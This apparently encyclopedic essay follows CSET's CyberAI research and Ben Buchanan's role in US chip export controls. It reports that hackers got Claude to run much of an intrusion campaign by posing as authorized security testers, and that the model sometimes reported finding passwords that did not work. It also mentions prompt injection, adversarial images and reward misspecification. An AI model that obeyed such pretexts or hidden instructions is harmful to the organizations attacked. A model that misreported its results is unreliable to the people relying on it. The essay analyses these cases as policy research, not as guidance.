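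CSET's cyber researchers expected the earliest gains from AI to be in spearphishing, or sending messages written to deceive a particular person. In one experiment, a program wrote tweets to politically active users that included a harmless link, and 20 percent of the recipients clicked it. In 2019 a criminal used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice and persuaded an employee to transfer $243,000.

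The CSET researchers thought reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, could be a "game changer" over the longer term. It might eventually let software find its way through a network as a skilled person does. They admitted this was speculative, but they had noticed that experts had badly underestimated the technique before. Some had thought a computer was ten years from beating the best human players at Go, but DeepMind's program did it in less than two.

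The CSET researchers thought the question of whether AI would help attackers or defenders more was too broad to be useful, much as Slayton had said of cyberspace in general. They expected organizations with money and expertise, above all the great powers, to benefit most, so they urged the United States to start developing both offensive and defensive tools early.

Musser wrote a companion study on defense, *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, with Ashton Garriott, a former student analyst at CSET. Musser and Garriott (2021) pointed out that defenders had used machine learning for nearly twenty years, in spam filters and similar products, while attacks kept increasing. In some industries, the number of events that might signal an attack had grown from several hundred a day to several million, and companies could not have coped without software to sort them. But Musser and Garriott would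 call the technology transformative only if people had fewer threats to handle than in the past, or if the way defenders worked really changed. They expected only gradual improvement unless researchers made further breakthroughs.

### AI in real intrusions

The safest forecast, about spearphishing, came true. In a 2024 experiment led by Fred Heiding of Harvard, 54 percent of recipients clicked on links in messages that AI had researched and written by itself. The rate was the same for messages written by human experts and 12 percent for generic messages.

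It took longer for AI to carry out a whole intrusion. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude against about thirty organizations that September and had broken into a few. EA Crux Project, an online reference work on AI risk, puts the AI's share of such a campaign at 80 to 90 percent. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. The model made mistakes and sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work.

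Buchanan and colleagues were right that a machine might one day handle most of the kill chain. They were also right that it would use familiar tools, since the hackers relied mainly on security software that anyone could download. Reinforcement learning also mattered, because AI companies used it to teach their models to write code and complete long tasks.

But the obstacles CSET's researchers had counted on turned out to be weak. They had assumed that an attacker would have to build a machine learning system for hacking, which would take data and experts. The Chinese hackers instead used a general model that a company had already trained. They did not need the victims' emails to train it, and they needed far less expertise than building such a system would have taken.

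That also undermined the forecast that great powers would gain the most. A state was behind the September campaign, but a month earlier Anthropic had reported that a single criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand payment. Buchanan and colleagues had allowed for this, predicting that the barriers might fall "before long" as tools became easier to use.

The need for skilled labor had long limited the number of attacks. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites earlier research finding that turning a software flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average, and that specialists' knowledge went out of date in about three years. If AI replaces that labor, attackers can target many more victims, including organizations that are slow to improve their defenses.

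Lohn drew a different lesson from the September campaign in an opinion piece that CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarizes. He argued that the hackers' tools were not new, but he worried about the effect on "defense in depth", in which defenders set up several layers of protection so that an intruder who gets past one meets another. He doubted the layers would hold against an attacker that adapts to each of them and works on a large scale.

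Specialists still disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall. Earlier that year, Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* listed 44 ways he expected AI to affect cyber conflict and concluded that no single answer covered them all. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) was more pessimistic. It said AI had helped defenders so far but warned that the newest models may favor attackers, partly because the most capable ones are becoming more expensive to run.

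An article in Lawfare argued the opposite about conflicts between states. Its argument was that large organizations' networks produce plenty of data for defensive AI to learn from, so automation should help attackers least against the most important targets. This is a version of the data argument from 2020 and rests on evidence up to early 2025. The September campaign does not refute it, since most of the thirty targets apparently kept the hackers out. The article also warned of a danger that Buchanan would have recognized. As hacking gets harder, a state may gamble on a single dramatic strike and start an unintended escalation.

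Defenders got a breakthrough of the kind Musser and Garriott had said they would need. In the final of a DARPA contest in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43 of them. By Musser and Garriott's definition, this breakthrough is transformative if it changes how defenders work or permanently reduces the threats people have to deal with. It seems likely to change how defenders work, but nobody has yet shown that it permanently reduces threats.

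### Attacks on AI systems

*Automating Cyber Attacks* treated AI mainly as a tool for hackers, but a month later Lohn (2020) wrote about AI as their target. *Hacking AI* classified attacks on machine learning by the three kinds of harm that computer security specialists consider for any system. An attack on integrity makes a model err, an attack on confidentiality makes it reveal information, and an attack on availability slows or stops it.

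Lohn demonstrated the first kind on a photograph of Healy Hall, the best-known building at Georgetown. A common image recognition program labeled it a castle with 85.8 percent confidence, which was reasonable because the program had never been trained to recognize universities. Lohn then changed the image so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and the program labeled it a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. He made several altered versions in an afternoon.

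The test was easier than most real attacks would be, because Lohn had an exact copy of the program. An attacker without a copy could still have a good chance of making the program misidentify the building, but would find it harder to make it give the specific label "triceratops". The problem also extended beyond photographs. In 2019 researchers at the Chinese company Tencent made a Tesla swerve by putting small stickers on the road.

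Confidentiality attacks extract information by observing how a system responds. Suppose a company trains a program on patients' records to diagnose illness. The program may be more confident in diagnosing those patients than in diagnosing strangers with similar symptoms, so an outsider who compares its answers could infer that a particular person was among the patients. Deleting the original records does not prevent this, because the program has already learned from them.

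Lohn had four findings for officials. Machine learning brings new risks, which officials must weigh against its benefits in each case. New defenses may help only briefly, because retraining a model takes more resources than finding another attack. Protection is more likely to come from the design of the whole system. For example, a car that misreads a stop sign can still brake if its laser detects crossing traffic. Although the United States could attack other countries' AI systems, the drawbacks often outweigh the benefits. Lohn also wanted people to be able to intervene, a safeguard that Danzig had doubted.

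The fourth finding came from cyber policy, where diplomats had spent years working on norms for hacking. Lohn reasoned that the United States had the most to gain from AI and therefore the most to lose if attacks on AI systems became normal. He thought restraint might also win over AI researchers whom the Pentagon hoped to recruit. He did not expect rivals to follow such norms in wartime, but thought it worth declaring civilian systems and critical infrastructure off limits.

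Of the three studies, this one made the most original use of cyber policy's ideas, because Lohn applied concepts meant for networks to the models themselves. The project continued this work with Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, where Jim Dempsey had already proposed disclosure rules for flaws in AI. Their joint study, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), covered the risks and the law at greater length.

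Lohn's central warning, that developers often cannot patch these weaknesses the way they patch ordinary software, has held up well. Chatbots and AI agents read text from strangers, and attackers can hide instructions in it. In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that developers might never be able to prevent such attacks completely. The Chinese hackers who used Claude also had to deceive it first, by pretending to be security professionals running authorized tests.

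### GPT-3 and propaganda

The third study, CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in May 2021, extended the project to disinformation. OpenAI had introduced GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, in 2020 and gave the CyberAI researchers free access before the public could use it. They tested it on six tasks to see whether it could write material for a propaganda campaign.

GPT-3 was best at producing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, and needed little help. It could write a story to fit a headline and did reasonably well at rewriting news articles to favor one side, though the researchers tested only a few articles. It easily imitated the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory. When a person guided it and chose among its drafts, it produced within minutes messages aimed at particular ethnic or religious groups, using racist language and stereotypes.

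For the last task, persuasion, the researchers surveyed Americans about withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China. Participants read short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected. *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input* (Dunhill, 2021) reports 1,171 participants, while Infosecurity Magazine (2021), covering a talk by the researchers, reports about 1,700.

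Accounts of the result differ too. In their summary, the researchers say the share of respondents opposed to sanctions doubled after reading five messages. In Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale*, the researchers say readers were 50 percent more likely than a control group to oppose sanctions. Dunhill reports 54 percent. All of these are large effects for a few sentences. Readers found the messages at least somewhat convincing 63 percent of the time.

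The survey measured what people thought immediately after reading, on a subject many of them had probably not considered much. Musser said nobody knew how long the effect would last. Because humans had picked the messages, the result also reflected their work with GPT-3 rather than GPT-3 alone. The researchers accepted this and thought propagandists would work the same way. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) reported that the researchers did not believe any existing system could replace the whole Internet Research Agency, the Russian organization that had used hundreds of people to interfere in the 2016 election.

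The CSET researchers advised governments and platforms to pursue the fake accounts that spread GPT-3's messages, since nobody could reliably recognize the text. Lohn, presenting the work at a security conference, said that running GPT-3 on a large scale cost too much for individual hackers but not for powerful states, and that anyone who tried would need a large number of accounts.

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) later found, in *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda*, that GPT-3 could write propaganda that persuaded readers nearly as well as real examples from Iran and Russia. Governments also adopted the technology, as the CyberAI researchers had thought they might. In May 2024 OpenAI said that it had stopped five covert campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models, but that none had gained much of an audience by using them.

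Later evidence is similar. Oxford Analytica's *AI has enhanced China's US disinformation campaigns* finds that China uses AI in campaigns against the United States, with limited impact so far. Survey participants read whatever the researcher gives them, but a propagandist has to attract readers, so a large effect in a survey need not mean a large effect on an election. The CyberAI team understood this when it advised targeting accounts. AI has since made that harder too, because it can quickly create false profiles to go with the text. Some American social media companies have also relaxed their measures against disinformation, and the US government has scaled back its own.

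### Adversaries, accidents and the people left out

Each of these studies started with someone who wants to do harm, whether a hacker, a saboteur or a foreign propagandist. The researchers then asked what this person would have to do and whether AI would make it easier than existing methods did. The approach drew heavily on cyber policy's skeptics. Two of the studies are subtitled "Hype and Reality", and most of their forecasts were specific enough that events could prove them wrong.

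The habit of comparing AI with existing tools also led to the researchers' biggest error. In 2020, a hacker was usually better off using ordinary automation than building a machine learning system. But the comparison left out the possibility that a company would build a general system for purposes other than hacking and sell it cheaply to everyone.

CSET's cyber researchers also omitted a more basic threat, an AI system that causes harm without an attacker. In *Automating Cyber Attacks*, Buchanan and colleagues explained that programmers give a reinforcement learning system a reward that "corresponds to the desired outcomes". AI safety researchers worry about cases where the reward does not match those outcomes and the system earns it in a way nobody wanted. Buchanan knew this research and had recommended some of it to Congress in 2018. His agenda for CyberAI included accidents, but these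 mostly involved people who lost control of a weapon or misunderstood it. The standard example was the Morris worm of 1988, which disabled more than 2,000 computers in 15 hours and apparently did far more damage than its author intended.

Other people at CSET did write about accidents. Toner and Arnold's 2021 brief, which CSET's *Human Computer Interaction* page summarizes, used realistic scenarios to show how much damage malfunctions might do as more organizations came to rely on machine learning. In a series of papers that began the same year, Toner and Tim Rudner explained three problems to officials: making systems work reliably in unfamiliar conditions, understanding what the systems are doing, and specifying what they should do. The first problem overlaps with Lohn's work, because an altered photograph is an unfamiliar condition. The third had no counterpart in CyberAI's early studies.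 CSET as a whole therefore described a broader range of dangers than its cyber specialists did in their own publications.

Harm to workers and citizens got less attention. Lohn mentioned bias briefly, and the GPT-3 team called the model's racist language a particular concern, though mainly because of what a propagandist could do with it. Workers came up as a scarce resource in studies of how to train more cyber specialists, and citizens as the audience for foreign disinformation. The three studies include no cases of people losing jobs to AI or going to prison because of a faulty score. Buchanan and Miller had put bias at the top of their list in 2017, but by 2020 Buchanan was writing for a narrower audience, and had said in the agenda that it would examine national security and leave other questions to other researchers.

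The project has since widened its scope. CSET's *CyberAI* page lists a September 2026 report by Lohn, who argues that winning the AI race does not guarantee economic or military benefits unless a country knows how it will use its lead. The page also lists a study of how to track the location of advanced chips and a July 2026 article by CyberAI researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer on why AI systems misbehave.

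### AI that automates AI research

Shea-Blymyer also helped write *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), CSET's report on AI systems that carry out AI research, a danger that doesn't involve hackers. CSET published the report in January 2026, based on a workshop it had held in July 2025. Toner co-wrote it, as did Saif Khan, who had studied chips at CSET, and several outside researchers who worked on the risks of advanced AI.

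Leading companies already used their own models in research, so each generation helped build the next. The participants disagreed about where this would lead. Some observers expected companies to automate the research completely, which could speed up progress sharply and leave people less able to understand or control the results. Others, CSET reported, saw the models as a mundane extension of the software researchers had always used.

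CyberAI had faced the same choice between hype and reality in 2020, but the kill chain offers little help with it here. Defenders can interrupt an intrusion at any step because an enemy is carrying it out. In this case a company's own staff take the steps, and they want the research to succeed.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to develop the ability to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) examined the letter's three claims: that companies were close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that preparing to slow it down was a good response. They called their 23 recommendations "low-regret" because they thought the government would lose little by adopting them even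 if the employees were wrong.

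## Ben Buchanan, the White House and the chip export controls

On October 7, 2022, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would require a license to sell China the chips best suited to training large AI models, and announced that it would refuse most applications. Ben Buchanan, the scholar of hacking who had led CSET's CyberAI project, was one of a handful of White House officials behind the rule. He had joined the White House in 2021 and served as a director on the National Security Council. He became Special Advisor for AI in 2023 and left with the Biden administration in January 2025. His next post was a Johns Hopkins University professorship named after Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, according to an author's note to an article by Buchanan and Collins.

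### From hacking to computing power

Buchanan became curious about AI in 2014 or 2015, while hacking was still his main subject. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he said he enjoyed the contest between attackers and defenders in cyber operations, which he called "cops and robbers on the internet". But AI raised questions about intelligence and humanity, and he expected it to affect far more than computer networks. He said he hadn't known where the technology was heading. The change of subject took years, and he published a second book on hacking, *The Hacker and the State*, in 2020.

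In April 2018 Buchanan told Congress that data was the most vital of AI's three ingredients, but by the summer of 2020 he thought it was computing power, or compute. He called a January 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI the strongest technical signal of compute's importance. They had trained language models of many sizes and measured how badly each one predicted the next word of a text. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the error by about 11 percent. That is a modest gain for a large expense, but the pattern held over a very wide range, so a company could use it to predict a bigger model's error before paying to train it. In May 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which showed how much a model could do when a company made that investment. Buchanan said the two results convinced him and others who were about to join the Biden administration.

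### The AI triad and an early warning about chip controls

In *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy*, published in August 2020, Buchanan (2020) summed up modern AI for officials in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." An official's priorities depend on which part of this triad seems most important. An official who puts algorithms first will want to attract the talented researchers who invent them, and so will care about visas. One who puts data first will ask which data sets the government can share, how to protect privacy, and whether a state gains from watching its citizens closely. One who puts computing power first will focus on chips, and therefore on factories, subsidies and export controls, which require a license to sell certain goods abroad. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI risk,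 includes Buchanan's paper among its core readings.

Advanced chips are physical objects made in a few very expensive factories, so compute is much easier to stop at a border than data or published algorithms, which anyone can copy. Cyber policy had a discouraging precedent for controlling things that people can copy. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed to cover software for breaking into computers. The Commerce Department proposed rules to implement this in 2015, but dropped the proposal after security researchers objected that they would need licenses to tell one another about flaws.

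Buchanan took this argument to a wider audience that summer in a Foreign Affairs article, which Majalla reprinted as *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*. He cited OpenAI's estimate that the compute used in the largest AI projects grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. If a phone battery that lasted a day in 2012 had improved by the same factor, it would have lasted more than 800 years in 2018. Training GPT-3 took the equivalent of 3,640 quadrillion calculations every second for a day.

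The growing cost of making chips favored the United States and its allies. A new chip factory cost more than $20 billion, and some of its machines cost over $100 million each. American companies dominated the software for designing chips. American, Japanese and Dutch companies together controlled more than 90 percent of the market for chipmaking machines. China had been trying to catch up since 1977, when its planners thought they could be internationally competitive within several years. In 2020 it still imported 84 percent of its chips, and foreign companies made half of the rest.

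Buchanan suggested that the United States could use export controls to slow China's AI development, but he warned that removing Western chips from the Chinese market would reduce competition for Chinese chipmakers and might help them in the long run. The triad paper included a similar warning. Buchanan thought restricting chipmaking machines was more promising, because China was less likely to be able to build those itself.

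By 2022 he favored the most aggressive controls on both chips and machines. He later told ChinaTalk that his view had been "always maximalist", which is hard to reconcile with what he published in 2020. The scaling results do not explain the change, because he already knew about them when he wrote the warning. He was fairly consistent about machines, and in 2025 he still regretted that the government had not restricted them more severely at the start. On chips, some circumstances had changed. He had written in 2020 that the opportunity to act was probably closing, and two years had passed. The United States had also just imposed sweeping technology controls on Russia.

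### The White House group

Buchanan credited the controls to a small group that arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced that compute mattered. He named Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins. Judging by their earlier careers, he was the only one of the five who came from cyber policy.

Chhabra ran the technology and national security staff at the National Security Council (Brookings, 2022). He had studied China's growing influence as a fellow at Brookings, and he returned there for a talk a week before the rule came out. In 2017 he had commented on a draft of Buchanan and Miller's guide to machine learning. Khan, a former patent lawyer, had studied the chip industry at CSET. McGuire was a State Department official. Collins, whose full first name is Tantum, had worked at DeepMind and helped General Stanley McChrystal write a book about military organization.

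Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, also worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and hired Buchanan. Buchanan recalled Matheny asking how many other opportunities like chips the group might be missing. They later tried something similar with biology equipment, but found nothing else that gave the United States as much leverage.

The group won the support it needed from Jake Sullivan, the national security advisor, while the pandemic, Afghanistan and Ukraine were taking up most of the White House's attention. It then spent much of 2021 and 2022 persuading other agencies. At one meeting, someone told "Professor Buchanan" that he had worked out the theory but they were there to deal with practice. Buchanan thought the theory had been the easy part, since he and others had published it in 2019 and 2020. He also thought it reasonable for the government to move slowly before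 cutting off a company as valuable as Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, from one of the world's largest markets.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

Sullivan (2022) explained the thinking behind the controls, without announcing them, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, a speech on September 16, 2022. He spoke at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group Eric Schmidt had set up after chairing a national commission on AI.

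The United States had long used what Sullivan called a "sliding scale", letting China buy older technology as long as American companies stayed a couple of generations ahead. As recently as 2021, Schmidt's commission had recommended a two-generation lead in chips. Sullivan said this was no longer enough. The United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible", he said, because so many other technologies depend on advanced chips.

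The other part of Sullivan's argument came from the war in Ukraine. After Russia invaded, the United States and its allies stopped selling it advanced technology, and Sullivan said the Russians were putting chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time as well as deny it particular goods. He discussed cybersecurity only briefly, as one way to stop theft. China could try to steal chip designs, but they would be of limited use without the ability to manufacture the chips.

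The government had already taken a first step in late August, when it sent Nvidia and its rival AMD notices limiting exports of some of their chips, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022).

### The rule of October 7, 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) turned the group's argument into law. The Commerce Department bureau had to define an AI chip without listing products by name, since manufacturers could rename or redesign them. The rule set thresholds on two measurements, and a chip needed a license only if it reached both.

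The controls measured a chip's speed by multiplying the number of operations it could perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Chips perform more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, so multiplying by the number of bits makes speeds at different precisions comparable. The threshold was 4,800, which a chip could reach with 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

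The other measurement was how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, and its threshold was 600 gigabytes a second. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that have to share their results constantly, so a fast chip with a slow connection sits idle much of the time. Graphics cards for video games also calculate quickly, but companies could keep selling them because their connections are slower. Nvidia's A100, then widely used for AI, reached both thresholds.

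Nvidia and AMD have their chips made mainly in Taiwan, so a rule covering only goods shipped from the United States would have missed most of them. The bureau therefore used a "foreign direct product rule", which applies American export law to goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. It wrote two new such rules, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputers, and broadened a third to cover 28 Chinese organizations already on a blacklist. These organizations included seven national supercomputing centers, the National University of Defense Technology, and AI companies such as SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.

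The remaining provisions were meant to keep China from making advanced chips itself. Companies needed licenses to supply certain machines, or to supply any goods covered by American export law to Chinese factories that made advanced chips. American citizens and residents also needed a license to help such factories, even with equipment that had no connection to the United States. The bureau would refuse most applications by default, but would decide case by case for factories in China owned by American or allied companies. It expected about 1,700 more applications a year.

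The bureau officially justified the controls by saying that China used advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. It also cited China's intention to lead the world in AI by 2030, the goal in the plan that DigiChina had translated five years earlier. Its examples of military uses included radar, jamming and signals intelligence, but not cyber attacks.

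Gregory Allen, who had known Buchanan since their time at Harvard's Belfer Center, questioned him about these reasons in December 2024. In the transcript, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Allen noted that a rule has to state enough to satisfy the law but need not list everything its drafters were thinking. He asked whether they had also foreseen much more powerful AI. Speaking only for himself, Buchanan said he had believed since before he joined the government that such systems would matter for national security and would depend on compute. He also said that China's use of American chips in weapons programs was indisputable and justified the policy without any forecast about AI. Allen replied that allies might have been easier to persuade if the government had explained its view of AI in 2022. Buchanan thought allied officials had probably paid more attention to Sullivan's speech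 than to a dense regulation.

Cyber policy therefore influenced the rule mostly through Buchanan's career. A cyber program helped him learn about AI and get to know future colleagues, and he learned to explain technology to officials at Harvard and CSET. But the idea behind the rule combined AI researchers' measurements with research on the chip industry and an older practice of keeping military technology from rivals, none of which required knowing about the cybersecurity dilemma.

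### The controls from 2023 to 2026

Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with the same calculating speed but a connection slow enough to avoid the rule. In October 2023 the government dropped the connection threshold and added a measure of performance density, which is a chip's processing power relative to its size. This makes it harder to get around the controls by using many smaller chips. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would have preferred a measure of this kind from the start.

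He also wished the government had been tougher on chipmaking machines. It could have used a foreign direct product rule to block nearly all of them, including Dutch and Japanese ones, but it chose to negotiate with the Netherlands and Japan, which later adopted their own restrictions. He was proud that the allies had joined, though he took no personal credit. But according to his interviewer, Jordan Schneider, exports of these machines to China doubled after the controls took effect. In December 2024 the government added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. This memory feeds data to AI chips and had become more important to their performance since 2022.

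In January 2025, its last month in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. It would also have controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some AI models. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* called the rule technically impressive but warned that it would offend NATO allies such as Poland and the Baltic states. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

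In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales to China of the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed to stay below the thresholds, and a few months later it allowed them again. At the end of the year it decided to let China buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. Tang and Tran (2026) judged in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, that access to the H200 would help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term.

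The 2022 rule mostly did not restrict remote access, so Chinese companies that could not import the best chips could still rent them over the internet from data centers in other countries. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a new rule to stop this. The title uses the administration's name for AI. Unusually, the announcement said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it.

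The new rule took effect on November 19. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the main test. A supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million on the processing performance scale, or about as much as 2,500 chips that just reach the 2022 speed threshold. Linked data centers count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. Data centers already providing this much compute to such customers have 90 days to get a license. Exporters also need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand,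 where the government fears that buyers will divert them, although there is an exception for many American-owned operations.

American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists four congressional bills on chips and remote access, including a Remote Access Security Act.

China is working hard to replace American chips, as Buchanan warned in 2020, but it was already trying to do so before the controls. Tang and Tran found that the H200 decision did not appear to have changed China's plans. If the controls had been the main reason for those plans, relaxing the controls should have reduced the effort. But Chinese officials may have concluded that the United States, having cut off their supply once, could do it again, in which case later sales cannot undo the effect of the controls.

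China's effort has not yet produced chips as good as America's. In June 2026 Feith, who had worked on China policy under Trump, testified to Congress that China's best AI chips were much less capable than America's and falling further behind, largely because of the controls. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, estimated in Foreign Affairs that American companies controlled about 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10 percent. That gap is due partly to the controls and partly to American companies' much higher spending on data centers.

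### Buchanan as special advisor, and two other academics

From 2023, Buchanan worked in the office of the White House chief of staff, where he dealt with domestic policy as well as China. Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. A national security memorandum a year later directed the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to adopt the newest AI systems more quickly. Buchanan told Allen that these agencies thought they were already using AI, but mostly meant older programs that each did one task.

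His background in cyber policy had a clearer effect on a smaller project, DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. In 2023 he argued for a new version of the agency's 2016 hacking contest that would test what machine learning could do. DARPA then ran the challenge, where defenders made their breakthrough in August 2025.

Alondra Nelson, another academic who worked on AI in the Biden administration, stayed closer to her earlier subjects. A sociologist who had written about genetics and race, she led the White House science office's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding statement on issues such as discrimination and privacy. The Blueprint came out three days before the chip rule.

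Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, went to the Pentagon in 2022. His first book, *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), argued that whether armed forces adopt an innovation depends on how much it costs and how far they have to change to use it. At the Pentagon he ran an office for emerging capabilities and worked on the January 2023 revision of the policy on autonomous weapons. He also helped promote an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 56 countries had endorsed by December 2024. Allen contrasted this with talks at the United Nations, where governments had spent ten years without agreeing on a definition of autonomous weapons.

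Nelson's and Horowitz's best-known work in government continued their academic research. Buchanan is best known for the chip export controls, a subject he had hardly written about before 2020. He has since moved closer to Horowitz's subject, military innovation. He told ChinaTalk, using a classic example from that field, that Britain and France had invented the tank in the First World War, but that Germany learned to use it and overran them in the Second. He feared that the United States would invent the best AI and other countries would be quicker to put it to military use.

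In an article with Collins, he also argued that the government and AI companies need a "grand bargain". According to Foreign Affairs, which interviewed him about the article, they wrote that the American way of developing AI was reaching its limits and that the country could lose its dominance as a result.

### The charge of a conflict of interest

Some critics thought the officials responsible for AI policy were too close to the people who had paid for their research. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to several federal agencies about AI experts who had joined the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The law lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, which usually keep paying them. Cruz argued that such experts might shape policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". He named Dustin Moskovitz, the main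 donor to Open Philanthropy and, through it, to CSET, and accused large AI companies of using the arrangement to hold back competitors.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) drew on documents the newspaper had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. It reported that Matheny had hired Buchanan from CSET under an arrangement in which Georgetown paid his salary and benefits and the government reimbursed the university every month. In early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the White House, Moskovitz was a major investor in the first funding round of Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei co-founded. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls.

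Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every legal and ethical rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He noted that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The *Washington Examiner* acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

The dates support Buchanan, who had published his case for compute in the summer of 2020, before Anthropic existed. The reimbursements mean that taxpayers, not Moskovitz, ultimately paid his salary. The chip rule is a poor example of the behavior Cruz described, because it restricts what Chinese customers can buy and does nothing to stop an American start-up from competing with Anthropic. The reporting requirements in the 2023 executive order fit Cruz's complaint better, since they applied to American developers, but Buchanan said one chief executive had estimated that complying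 took about one employee's working day a year. Nvidia, the largest company with money at stake in the chip controls, opposed them.

Critics can fairly object to the influence of one donor's money. Matheny, Buchanan and Khan had all worked at CSET, which depended on it. Buchanan said that policymakers who understand the technology have a large advantage because so few people in government do. If he is right, a donor who pays for the training helps decide which views will have knowledgeable advocates. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls, since its Chinese rivals could compete better with more chips. Buchanan now does some advising for Anthropic, as he disclosed to ChinaTalk, and Chhabra went to work there. These later roles make suspicion about their motives harder to dismiss, though they don't show what the two were thinking in 2022.

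The *Washington Examiner* wrongly reported that the Trump administration had "rescinded the rule restricting chip exports". The rule the administration abandoned in 2025 was the AI Diffusion Rule, most of which it formally removed in November 2026. It has changed which chips China can buy, but has kept the system of controls that began in October 2022 and extended it to remote access.

### Objections to the race

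Sullivan's reference to the largest possible lead implies that the United States and China are competing for the same thing. This idea predated his speech and did not come from cyber policy. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kahl traced the emphasis on "competition" with China to the first Trump administration, and mentioned its 2017 National Security Strategy and 2018 National Defense Strategy.

In testimony to a congressional commission on China, Andrew Lohn of CSET warned Americans not to assume that China shared their "fixation on being at the bleeding edge" (Lohn, 2026). Chinese companies had taken the lead from American ones in open models, which anyone can download. Even large American companies used the Chinese models, because they could run them on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to OpenAI or Anthropic. A country with the most capable systems can therefore still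 lose customers to a rival with cheaper ones.

Buchanan partly accepted this. He divided the competition into building the best models, spreading them around the world, and using them for national security, and he said that the United States could win the first contest and still fall behind. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Buchanan's former colleague made nearly the same division but included economic uses in the third contest. This division answers the complaint that the idea of a race is too simple, but it leaves the United States with three races, and the controls probably help most in the first.

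Sullivan has also revised his view of China. In a later essay in Foreign Affairs, he wrote that American policy had assumed for decades that China was a few steps behind in the same race, an imitator that depended on Western technology. He no longer considered that a safe assumption, but he still wanted the United States to prevail.

CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* argues that cutting off technology is "a delaying action at best", and that education, research and foreign talent will matter more. Buchanan would have accepted much of this. He said the lead in compute "buys us time" and that the country would get no credit for the lead if it wasted that time. He wanted to use the time to produce more electricity for data centers and get AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

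People worried about AI accidents would want to spend some of that time on safety, and they fear that countries in a race won't. Buchanan replied, in his conversation with Allen, that precautions can make a technology advance faster. Early railroads had many accidents, and trains sped up after companies and the government agreed on safety standards. The comparison works best when an accident hurts the operator's own business and everyone can see what caused it. It is less reassuring about a failure that spreads to other countries, the kind Danzig had warned about in *Technology Roulette*.

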